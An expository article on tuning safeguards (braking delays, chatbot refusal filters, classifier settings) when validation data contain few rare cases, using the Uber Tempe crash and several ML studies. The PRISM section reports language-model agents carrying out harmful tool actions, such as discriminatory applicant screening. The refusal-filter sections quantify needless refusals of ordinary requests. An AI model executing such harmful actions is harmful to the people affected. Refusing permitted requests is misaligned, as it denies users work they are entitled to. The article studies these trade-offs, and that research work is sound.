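# Choosing safeguards with validation data that contain few rare cases

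## What a validation set measures and what it can miss

Many automated systems have a safeguard whose strength someone has to set, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a chatbot's refusal policy, a hospital ward alarm, or an emergency brake. Stronger settings prevent more harm but interfere more with ordinary use. Developers commonly try several settings on data held back from training and keep the one that scores best. This method depends on the data including situations where the safeguard is needed, which are often rare.

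### A braking delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and an ATG operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

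The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, stopped using her earlier positions whenever the label changed, and never correctly predicted her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. ATG had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, to give the system time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take control. ATG said it was concerned about false alarms, in which the car might detect a hazard that didn't exist and make an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre.

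The pause applied only in emergencies. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, defines these as situations that call for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or for a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. After the pause, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph.

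The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. The contributing factors include ATG's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not conclude that the delay killed the pedestrian, and its criticism of the pause is fairly mild. It says that briefly suppressing a planned motion "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since false alarms are to be expected in a system under development, but that the practice can be viewed as having reduced safety, particularly alongside the decision not to brake to lessen the severity of a crash. The formal finding is that this decision, which ruled out emergency braking when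 a crash was unavoidable, increased the risks of testing on public roads.

ATG's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The test car hit something in only two, a bollard in one and a parked car in the other. Driving like this gives a developer many chances to count needless hard stops, but here it had produced no collision with a pedestrian. How ATG chose one second is a separate question, and the case does not prove that a data set misled anyone. But the needless stops caused by readier braking show up in ordinary driving, while the collisions it would prevent rarely do.

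After the crash, ATG shortened the pause in steps, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. ATG reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Those tests don't show how many needless stops the same change would have caused at 45 mph in Tempe.

### How a developer picks a setting

Emergency braking is an *intervention*, meaning any change to a system that a developer can switch on or make stronger. One way to increase its *strength* in the Uber car was to shorten the pause. For a content filter, developers usually adjust the strength by changing a threshold.

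To choose a strength, a developer first lists candidates, such as a one-second pause, a half-second pause and no pause. The developer also needs a *validation set*, which is data held out from training and used to choose among settings. Holding data out matters because a system can do well on its training examples simply by memorising them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on: developers can do anything with the training data, but they rank models on the rest. The developer then runs every candidate on the validation set and scores each one, for example by the share of cases it handled correctly or the average cost it incurred. A selection rule then picks one, usually the candidate with the best score. A kind of case that is missing from the validation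 set has no influence on the result.

The most convenient source of validation data is the system's daily operation. A *typical sample* is a validation set drawn from that operation, with cases in their natural proportions. The *rare regime* is the set of uncommon or extreme cases in which the intervention helps, and its *prevalence*, π, is the share of all cases that belong to it.

π can be very small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have about a 60% chance of containing none. π also depends on whether a developer counts messages or users. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week,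 a sevenfold difference. It cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature. Because the relevant conversations are so rare, OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult ones in addition to measuring real use.

Two error rates describe how a safeguard performs at a given strength. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it acts on, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it fails to act on. Strengthening a safeguard generally raises the false-positive rate and lowers the miss rate.

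A safeguard with a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms if the cases it looks for are rare. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test catches every sick person and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, it would flag all 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. People who monitor such a safeguard will see almost only false alarms and feel some pressure to make it less sensitive.

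### The expected loss

The costs and benefits of a strength s fit into one expression, the expected loss per case:

loss(s) = (1 − π)·c(s) + π·L·m(s)

- π is the prevalence, the probability that a case belongs to the rare regime, and 1 − π is the probability that it is an ordinary one.
- c(s) is the average cost that the intervention imposes on an ordinary case at strength s, such as a needless stop or a refused harmless question. If the safeguard either acts or does not, c(s) is the false-positive rate multiplied by the cost of one false alarm.
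- L is the harm that a rare case does when nothing prevents any of it, in the same units as c.
- m(s) is the share of that harm which the intervention fails to prevent at strength s. It equals 1 if the intervention prevents nothing and 0 if it prevents everything.

The best strength minimizes the sum. Typically c(s) rises with s while m(s) falls, so the minimum is where a little more strength would add as much to the sum through ordinary cases as it removed through rare ones.

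The share m(s) equals the miss rate only if every missed case does its full harm and every caught case does none. For example, Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking turned on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. This braking was inactive whenever ATG's system was driving. The NTSB reports that in the simulations it avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed ideal sensors. If each collision counts as a miss, the miss rate is 3 in 20, but the share of harm remaining would be lower because a person is much more likely to survive an impact at 10 mph than at 39 mph. Under ATG's rule against braking merely to soften a crash, this reduction in harm did not count.

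The second term can be large even when the regime is rare, because it multiplies π by L. A regime that makes up one case in 2,000 can matter as much as all the other cases combined if the harm in each of its cases is about 2,000 times the average harm in an ordinary case. L is also hard to set, because putting a death and a jolting stop on the same scale takes a judgement that validation data cannot supply.

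In a typical sample, nearly every case helps estimate c(s), but only a handful, or none, help estimate m(s). If the sample contains no dangerous cases, the measured loss is just c(s), and the selection rule favours the weakest setting. The next section works through this bias in numbers. A validation set of only dangerous cases produces the opposite bias, because it measures only L·m(s), so the rule favours the strongest setting, however much that setting burdens everybody in ordinary use.

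The score can also hide poor performance on rare cases, even when the validation set includes some. Plain accuracy counts a missed emergency and a needless stop as one error each, so it sets L, the loss from a missed emergency, equal to the loss from a false alarm. A developer who chooses a safeguard by accuracy therefore gives rare cases no extra weight, even after collecting them carefully.

### Problems that resemble this one

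A validation score can fail to predict real-world performance for other reasons, which call for different fixes. One is overfitting to the validation set through repeated use. If a developer tries enough variants on the same test, the best score will be partly luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by chance.

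Luck contributes less to the winning score when the variants are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that picking the best of 27 related variants can require the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. Neighbouring strengths of a single safeguard, scored on the same fixed cases, should be more alike than most variants, so luck should affect the choice of a strength less than it affects a leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. Where overfitting does occur, a fresh sample from the same source exposes it, but such a sample doesn't make up for missing rare cases, because it will have too few of them as well.

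The distribution of data can also change between a model's training and its use, which *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls data shift. Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 show how such a change can affect a warning system. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.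 A threshold chosen in 2019 could have suited that year's patients, but a shortage of rare cases distorts the choice of threshold from the start, even if the data never change.

Lastly, a score may measure the wrong thing in common and rare cases alike. California requires companies that test automated cars to report each year how often their systems disengage, meaning that the operator takes over or the system gives up control. The NTSB notes a criticism of this rule: a developer can lower the count by raising the threshold for disengagement, which lets the car keep driving closer to the limit of what it can safely handle, while a more cautious developer that requires several redundant safety checks may report more disengagements. Because the count rewards the wrong behaviour both on quiet roads and in emergencies, adding emergencies to the data would not fix the problem.

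## How selection on typical data favours weak interventions

Suppose a chatbot has a refusal filter that its developer can set to strength 0 (off), 1 or 2. One request in 2,000 is dangerous, so π = 0.0005. Strength 1 wrongly refuses 0.2% of ordinary requests and prevents 60% of the harm that dangerous requests would do. Strength 2 wrongly refuses 1% and prevents 90%. The developer judges that the harm from a dangerous request, if not prevented, is as bad as 100 false refusals, so L = 100, measured in false refusals.

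For strength 2, the expected loss per request is 0.9995 × 0.01 + 0.0005 × 100 × 0.1, or about 0.015. The expected loss is 0.022 for strength 1 and 0.050 for strength 0, which leaves the filter off. Strength 2 is the best choice, and leaving the filter off more than triples the loss. In a million requests with the filter off, 500 dangerous requests do as much harm as 50,000 false refusals. At strength 2, the remaining harm equals the harm from 5,000 false refusals, and the filter also causes about 10,000 actual false refusals.

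| Strength | Ordinary requests wrongly refused | Harm prevented | True loss per request | Average measured loss if the set has no dangerous requests | Loss if every error counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 60% | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 1% | 90% | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |

The developer has to estimate these rates, here from a typical sample of 1,000 requests. The sample may contain no dangerous requests (*absence*). The score may give dangerous requests too little weight (*dilution*). Or the sample may contain so few of them that the result depends on chance (*noise*).

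### Absence: no rare cases in the set

The probability that a set of n independent requests contains no dangerous ones is (1 − π)^n. For 1,000 requests this is 0.9995^1000, or 61%. On such a set, strength 0 makes no errors, strength 1 makes about two and strength 2 about ten, so strength 0 has the fewest errors. Raising L doesn't change this, because L applies only to dangerous requests and the set has none.

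A larger validation set is more likely to contain a dangerous request. The chance of finding none falls to 37% with 2,000 requests, 8% with 5,000 and 0.7% with 10,000. But the rarer dangerous requests are, the larger the set must be. If only one request in 100,000 were dangerous, a set of 10,000 would still contain none 90% of the time.

The measured loss is still correct on average. If the developer drew many sets of 1,000, the measured loss of strength 0 would average 0.050, its true loss. But no single set gives that figure. In 61% of sets the measured loss of strength 0 is zero, and in another 30%, which contain exactly one dangerous request, it is 0.1, twice the true value. A developer who draws one set will probably see no harm from leaving the filter off.

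The same thing can happen when a company tests a whole model before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. More realistic tests don't remove the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it has in real use, and notes that such direct measurement is poor at measuring very rare behaviour.

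### Dilution: rare cases that count for too little

Now suppose the developer has unlimited data, and so knows the filter's true error rates, but scores it by plain accuracy, which sets L to 1 instead of 100. The filter is wrong on 0.05% of requests at strength 0, 0.22% at strength 1 and 1.0% at strength 2, so accuracy is highest, at 99.95%, when the filter is off.

The choice depends on L. Strength 0 has the lowest loss if L is below about 7, strength 1 if it is between 7 and 53, and strength 2 above that. (Strength 1 overtakes strength 0 where 0.0005 × L × 0.6, the extra harm it prevents, exceeds its 0.002 in false refusals.)

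An experiment with medical images shows how little a few rare cases can affect an accuracy score. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals. One hospital supplied 98% of the healthy images, and the other supplied 98% of the cancerous ones. The two hospitals' images differ in colour, so the classifier could score well by learning to tell the hospitals apart. The validation set had 200 images in the same proportions, so two healthy and two cancerous images broke the pattern.

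Delzer and Bender kept the version of the classifier with the highest validation accuracy, 99%. It made two errors on 200 images, and the group scores show that these were the only two images from one rare group. The validation set therefore already contained evidence of the problem, but getting the whole group wrong lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. On a balanced test set, the classifier was right on 9.2% of the images in its worst group. A synthetic task gave a similar result, with 97.5% accuracy in validation and 1.8% on the worst group in testing. The training data had the same imbalance, so the selection rule didn't cause the whole failure.

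*The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a paper on rare diseases in medical AI, says that deciding how much weight to give rare cases is a political choice as well as a technical one, since cardiologists and emergency physicians may disagree about how much it matters to detect a particular rare condition. It argues that anyone who would set the weight near zero should have to justify it. A developer who uses accuracy by default gives rare cases a low weight without justifying that choice.

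*The Average Patient Fallacy* also warns of the reverse mistake, which is to emphasise rare cases so much that the system gets worse for common ones. Suppose the refusal filter also had a strength 3, which wrongly refuses 4% of ordinary requests and prevents 97% of the harm. At L = 100 its loss is 0.041, not much better than having no filter, but a developer who set L at 1,000 would still choose strength 3.

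### Noise: one or two rare cases

A set of 1,000 requests contains exactly one dangerous request 30% of the time, two 8% of the time, and three or more 1.4% of the time. To see what the developer would choose on these sets, assume that the filter either blocks a dangerous request or doesn't, and that strength 2 blocks everything strength 1 blocks. Assume that L is correctly set at 100, and that each strength makes its average number of false refusals, which is two for strength 1 and ten for strength 2.

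With one dangerous request in the set, the result depends on which request it happens to be:

- There is a 60% chance that strength 1 blocks it. Strength 2 blocks it too, but makes more false refusals, so strength 1 wins.
- There is a 30% chance that only strength 2 blocks it. The other settings each lose at least 100 points against its 10, so strength 2 wins.
- There is a 10% chance that neither blocks it. Both then add false refusals for no visible benefit, so strength 0 wins.

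The developer therefore picks the best setting on only 30% of these sets, compared with 51% of sets with two dangerous requests. Across all possible sets of 1,000, including those with no dangerous request, the developer picks strength 0 about 64% of the time, strength 1 about 22% and strength 2 about 14%. The true loss of the chosen setting averages 0.039, compared with 0.015 for the best setting.

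Noise can also lead to a setting that is too strong. When a sample of 1,000 requests contains one dangerous request, danger looks twice as common as it is. If strength 3 were available, there would be a 7% chance that only strength 3 would block that request. Strength 3 would then lose 40 points and every other setting at least 100, so the developer would choose strength 3 and refuse 4% of ordinary requests because of one case.

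Delzer and Bender got noisy validation scores when they tried to repair their classifiers. One task was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities in photographs, and the validation set of 200 contained only two blond men. The repair method removes the model's reliance on a misleading feature, in this case gender, at a chosen layer of the network. To choose the layer, they averaged the accuracy on four groups (blond and non-blond men and women), which gives each group equal weight however small it is. This corrects for dilution, but one photograph of a blond man could move the score by 12.5 percentage points, while one of a blond woman moved it by about a quarter of a point. The validation score was highest with the repair at layer 1, but layer 6 did best on the much larger test set.

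As Delzer and Bender explain, a setting can be chosen because it gets both rare images right by luck, and a better one can be rejected because it misses an unusual image. But on a synthetic task in which the model had to tell dark squares from bright ones, two images were enough for the validation and test scores to agree on the best layer. Two examples can represent a group fairly well if its members are very similar, which seems less likely for dangerous requests to a chatbot. Scoring by the worst group alone is also sensitive to noise, and Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) found in *Shaky Prepend* that tuning on overall loss was often more reliable when there was little data.

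### Rules that prefer the smallest setting

Some settings will tie, so a developer needs a rule for choosing between them. When rare cases are missing, keeping the weakest tied setting reinforces the bias towards weak interventions, although it seems prudent because that setting interferes least with ordinary use. For example, strength 1 has a 13.5% chance of making no false refusals in 1,000 ordinary requests. If it makes none and the data contain no dangerous requests, it ties with strength 0 at zero errors, and the rule selects strength 0. Keeping the strongest tied setting would select strength 1, which has less than half the true loss of strength 0.

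A broader version of this rule treats two settings as tied if the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used such a rule for language models that can call software tools, for example to edit records or process job applications. They tested the models with requests for harmful actions, such as screening out applicants from poor neighbourhoods. To reduce unsafe calls, they shifted the models' activations (the numbers they compute internally as they read and answer) away from a direction associated with such calls. The size of this shift is the strength of the intervention.

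They tried six strengths from 0.25 to 8 on a validation set of 17 scenarios. They ruled out any strength that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than five percentage points, or raised the rate of any of four kinds of faulty output by more than five points. Among the rest, they found the largest reduction in tool calls that would change something, such as a record. They chose the smallest strength whose reduction was within one standard error of the largest. The standard error measures how much a result would vary from sample to sample. If no strength reduced these calls, they recorded a strength of zero, meaning no intervention.

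This rule avoids extra strength when the evidence for it is weak, but with rare and severe harms, the evidence stays weak until the dataset is large. For the refusal filter at L = 100, the rule would select strength 1 over strength 2 on any set of fewer than about 92,000 requests, even if every measured loss equalled the true loss. Strength 2 improves on strength 1 by only 0.007 per request, and most of its benefit comes from a few heavily weighted cases, so its standard error is large.

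The rule of Bonás and colleagues selected strengths that reduced unsafe actions where unsafe calls were common. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it selected a strength of 4, and unsafe actions on the final test fell from 547 of 787 responses to 338 of 790. For Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, it selected 0.25, the smallest strength on the list, and unsafe actions fell from 165 of 800 to 117 of 799.

The rule selected a strength of zero for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Neither model made an eligible call in its 340 validation responses, so no strength could reduce the number. On the final test, which used 40 other scenarios, the models without intervention took unsafe actions in 19 and 8 of their 800 responses each (2.4% and 1.0%).

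Bonás and colleagues caution that these figures don't show that the validation set hid a problem the intervention would have fixed. The validation count covers all valid calls that change something, while the final count covers only calls that an AI judge found to advance the harmful request, and the scenarios also differ. Because the final test reused the unmodified responses for the zero-strength setting, nobody measured whether shifting the Qwen models' activations would have prevented any of those 19 and 8 actions. Zero may even have been the right choice. The selected shift lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on legitimate tasks by about 2.5 percentage points, which is a large loss if only 1% or 2% of responses to harmful requests are unsafe.

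The Qwen result shows that the formula for absence, (1 − π)^n, can understate the chance of seeing no rare cases. If the 340 responses had been independent, each with the 2.4% chance of an unsafe action that the smaller model had on the final test, the chance of a zero count would have been about 3 in 10,000. But the responses came from only 17 scenarios, each in five languages and repeated four times, and unsafe behaviour clusters by scenario. On 16 other scenarios, which Bonás and colleagues used to choose the layer, the smaller Qwen model gave two unsafe responses in 2,560, both in the same family of related scenarios. When cases cluster, repeating a scenario adds responses but few new chances to find a rare failure, so n should be closer to the number of distinct scenarios than to the number of responses.

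### When missing rare cases reverse a comparison

In the refusal example, the absence of rare cases favours the weakest setting because stronger settings visibly worsen results on ordinary cases. When stronger settings do no such harm, selection can go wrong in a different way. *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (Larsson, 2026) studies a simple model that predicts a number from two yes-or-no features. One feature is present in half of the rows of data and the other in only a small share. The model estimates each feature's effect as a coefficient, and it adjusts the coefficients one row at a time to reduce its error.

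Larsson compares leaving the features unscaled with standardizing them, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Standardizing gives the few rare rows more influence, so the model learns the rare effect faster, but it also makes the rare coefficient more sensitive to noise. Both methods require choosing the learning rate (how large the adjustments are) and when to stop training.

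Larsson ran one set of 4,096 simulations in which the rare feature was present in 0.5% of rows and had ten times the effect of the common one. Training used at most 804 rows, about four of them rare. In each simulation, Larsson used a validation set of 128 rows to select the learning rate and stopping point that gave the lowest error on the rare rows. If the validation set had no rare rows, selection used aggregate loss, the average over all rows, instead. This happened in 2,206 simulations, close to the 2,156 expected from the formula for absence.

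Larsson then subtracted the unscaled method's true error on the rare group from the standardized method's, so a negative gap favours standardizing. The gap was −0.105 when the validation set included rare rows, +2.193 when it didn't, and +1.133 over all runs. With the learning rate and stopping point fixed in advance from exact calculations, it had been −0.0216. Standardizing was slightly better for the rare group under well-chosen settings but much worse when most of the validation sets contained no rare rows.

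If the rare coefficient is wrong by 1, predictions move by 0.995 on rare rows but by only 0.005 on ordinary ones, so the squared error is about 40,000 times smaller on an ordinary row. A validation set without rare rows therefore provides almost no check on that coefficient. It leaves the model's behaviour in rare cases close to unconstrained rather than reliably selecting a weak setting. This seems to hurt the standardized method more, because its rare coefficient responds more strongly to noise. As a result, a method designed to learn more from rare cases can do worse than one that largely ignores them.

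Larger validation sets reduced the problem. With 512 rows, 326 of the 4,096 sets had no rare rows, and with 2,048 rows none did.

### A reversal that better data did not prevent

Larsson also found a reversal that was not caused by missing rare cases. In this simulation, the rare feature was present in 2% of rows, and the model also learned an intercept, a constant that it adds to every prediction. With the learning rate and stopping point fixed in advance, standardizing was better for the rare group by 0.1046. When Larsson instead selected the best predictor from each training run using the exact error on the rare group, as if the validation set were infinitely large, the unscaled method was better by 0.0164. The unscaled method was also better, by 0.0075, when selection used validation sets of 2,048 rows. Every set contained rare rows.

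Fixing the settings in advance means choosing those that work best on average over many training runs, whereas picking a predictor after each run also takes advantage of chance variation in that run. If the picking uses exact risk, it can only lower the average error, but it may help one method more than another. Here it lowered the unscaled method's error by 0.2399 and the standardized method's by 0.1189, enough to change their order. Larsson calculated the best fixed settings among those tried, and standardizing still won with them, so poorly chosen fixed settings don't explain the reversal.

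The unscaled method gained more because its errors cancelled. In the selected predictors, the intercept and the rare coefficient were each off by about 0.67, nearly always in opposite directions, so their sum predicted rare rows almost perfectly. When the model had no intercept to learn, selection by exact risk narrowed the gap but did not reverse it in any of the 12 settings Larsson tried.

This cancellation comes with larger errors on ordinary rows, which an error score for the rare group doesn't measure. The rare coefficient has almost no effect on those rows, so nothing offsets the intercept's error. Larsson's figures imply that the selected predictors are off by about two thirds of a unit on the 98% of rows that are ordinary, roughly twice the error of predictors with settings fixed in advance.

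## Tuning for the average or for the worst group

With image classifiers, researchers can directly test how much the selection score matters by keeping the training method fixed and changing only the score they use to choose its settings. They usually compare average accuracy with *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup of the data where the model is least accurate.

### Two benchmarks with a misleading shortcut

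Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most birds in the training data appear on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by looking only at the background. The background is a *shortcut feature*, meaning it predicts the right answer in most of the training data but has nothing to do with why that answer is right.

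Two kinds of bird on two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on land are the largest group, with 3,498 of the 4,795 training images (73%), according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Waterbirds on land are the smallest, with 56 images (1.2%).

The other standard benchmark is CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs that Delzer and Bender's classifier was meant to sort into blond and non-blond. A classifier can use gender as a shortcut because few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.9%).

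Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, does badly on these small groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 72.6% on waterbirds on land. On CelebA the average was 95.6%, but accuracy on blond men was 47.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Changing only the score

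Liu and colleagues compared three training methods meant to protect rare groups without knowing which training images belong to them. Their own method, Just Train Twice, trains a first model briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those images repeated many times. The number of repeats controls how much extra weight those images get, and setting it to one gives ordinary training. Learning from Failure also gives extra weight to images that are hard for a first model, but it trains both models together. CVaR DRO concentrates on the fraction of training images with the highest loss at each step.

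The settings of each method were chosen twice, once for the highest average accuracy on the validation set and once for the highest worst-group accuracy on that set. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on the test set for each choice.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
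| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for the worst group instead of the average improved results on that group by between 14 and 53 points. When tuned for the average, all three methods did worse on the worst group than ordinary training tuned for the worst group (72.6% and 47.2%). A developer who adopted one of these methods to protect rare groups, but tuned it for the average, could have got a better result for the worst group by keeping ordinary training and tuning it for that group.

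Tuning for the average typically led to weaker regularisation (a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely) and longer training. Both undermine methods that reweight the training data, because extra weight on rare images has little effect once a model can fit every training image.

The CelebA results come from dilution, not missing cases. The published counts imply that the validation set has about 180 blond men, but they carry less than 1% of the weight in average accuracy.

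Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a related conclusion in 2021 about methods designed for data from unfamiliar sources. According to Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, the 2021 study found that how researchers select models can affect benchmark results more than the method itself. Under one consistent procedure, carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to select its settings.

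Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Idrissi and others in which selection by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. In their own comparison, the only choice was when to stop training each model. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average over six datasets, 15.0 points lower than stopping at the best point for the worst group. The loss was 30.9 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays whose smallest group is 0.3% of the training data, and only 1.9 points on MetaShift, where the smallest group is 8.6%. Rarity doesn't fully explain these differences, since the loss was 19.9 points on a set of clinical notes whose smallest group is 4.2%.

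### The price of protecting the worst group

On CelebA, Just Train Twice classified 88.0% of all test images correctly, compared with 95.6% for ordinary training. That is about 1,500 more errors across the 19,962 test images, but about 60 fewer among the roughly 180 blond men. If all other errors count equally, the trade is worthwhile only if a mistake on a blond man matters at least about 26 times as much as a mistake on anybody else.

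There may be good reasons for such a weight, but people can tune for worst-group accuracy without giving any. The measure depends only on the worst group, so tuning for it favours any gain for that group, however many errors this adds elsewhere, until another group becomes the worst. Part of the loss in average accuracy comes from not knowing the groups during training. Group DRO, which uses group labels for every training image, reached 88.9% on the worst group in CelebA with an average of 92.9%.

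Another drawback is false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. In diagnosis, for example, a model can find more of the sick patients in a neglected group by calling more X-rays abnormal, but then more of its positive results will be wrong. They conclude that worst-group accuracy should not be the only measure, particularly in medicine.

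### How many labelled cases it takes

Worst-group tuning needs a group label for each validation case, though sometimes a few rare cases are enough. Liu and colleagues cut the CelebA validation set to a twentieth of its size, or 993 images, which would contain about nine blond men. Just Train Twice still reached 82.2% accuracy on the worst group, against 81.1% with the full set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy held up with a tenth of the validation set (119 images) but fell from 86.7% to 76.0% with a twentieth.

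Nine images give a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of about 13 points if the true figure is 80%. That is enough to reject a setting that classifies 40% of blond men correctly, but not to reliably distinguish a setting at 78% from one at 81%. Small validation sets work here because the bad settings are much worse than the good ones.

The Waterbirds dataset also makes the task easier than a typical sample would. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images but about 11% of the validation and test images. About 60 validation images would therefore include six or seven of them, whereas 60 images drawn in the training proportions would have an even chance of including none.

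*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports a test that varied the share of validation cases with group labels. The selection score combined average accuracy on the whole validation set with worst-group accuracy on the labelled part, and gave the second more weight as the share of labels grew. Just Train Twice classified 42.1% of blond men correctly with no labels, 68.3% with labels for 2% of the cases, 80.5% with 5%, and 80.3% with 10%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose more slowly, from 62.7% with no labels to 84.4% with 10%. Since the number of labels and the weight on worst-group accuracy changed together, the test can't show how much each contributed.

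### When the worst group is a poor guide

Worst-group scores become less reliable when groups are very small or very numerous. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation where tuning for the average conflicts with tuning for the worst group. They fit a curve and used overlapping stretches of it as the groups. Correcting the predictions for one large group reduced the total error but made predictions worse for a small group that overlapped it.

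With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group reduced that group's loss. With 260 points it was unreliable, and for one of the four methods, a randomised one called Sleeping Expert, it led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss did. Protecting the worst group also doesn't always require a stronger intervention. In the simulation, tuning for total loss encouraged more corrections, including the one that hurt the small group, than tuning for the worst group did.

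In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of having many groups. They redrew photographs in various visual styles and made each style a shortcut for one class of object. Eight classes in eight styles give 64 groups, and 12 of each give 144. With so many groups, at least one is likely to score close to zero under almost any setting, so the worst-group score barely distinguishes good settings from bad ones. This also misleads automatic searches, which choose each new setting based on earlier scores.

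They proposed averaging the three worst groups instead. They trained models on a texture dataset, using equal numbers of images from every group, and compared three selection scores over 50 runs for each number of classes. With four or more classes, selecting by the average of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than selecting by the worst group alone. The likely reason is that the score of a single group was noisy. No group in this dataset can have had more than about 24 validation images, so one image moved a group's score by at least four points.

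With eight classes, even selecting by plain accuracy worked slightly better than selecting by worst-group accuracy. But Mussard and colleagues balanced the styles in their validation sets, so plain accuracy already gave unusual combinations about as much weight as common ones. The result doesn't support using plain accuracy on a typical sample, where unusual combinations would barely affect the score.

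### Tuning before conditions change

Sometimes the developer has no validation cases from the conditions that matter. Lawal and colleagues studied this with 12 methods that predict a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They used seven engineering datasets and tuned only on data from the original conditions, then tested the methods with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. In a soft shift, unfamiliar conditions became more common, but the tuning data still included some of them. In a hard shift, the tuning data included few or none. In one hard shift, the methods had to predict the strength of concrete more than 28 days old after training on younger concrete. In another, they had to predict a power plant's output during the hottest quarter of its hours.

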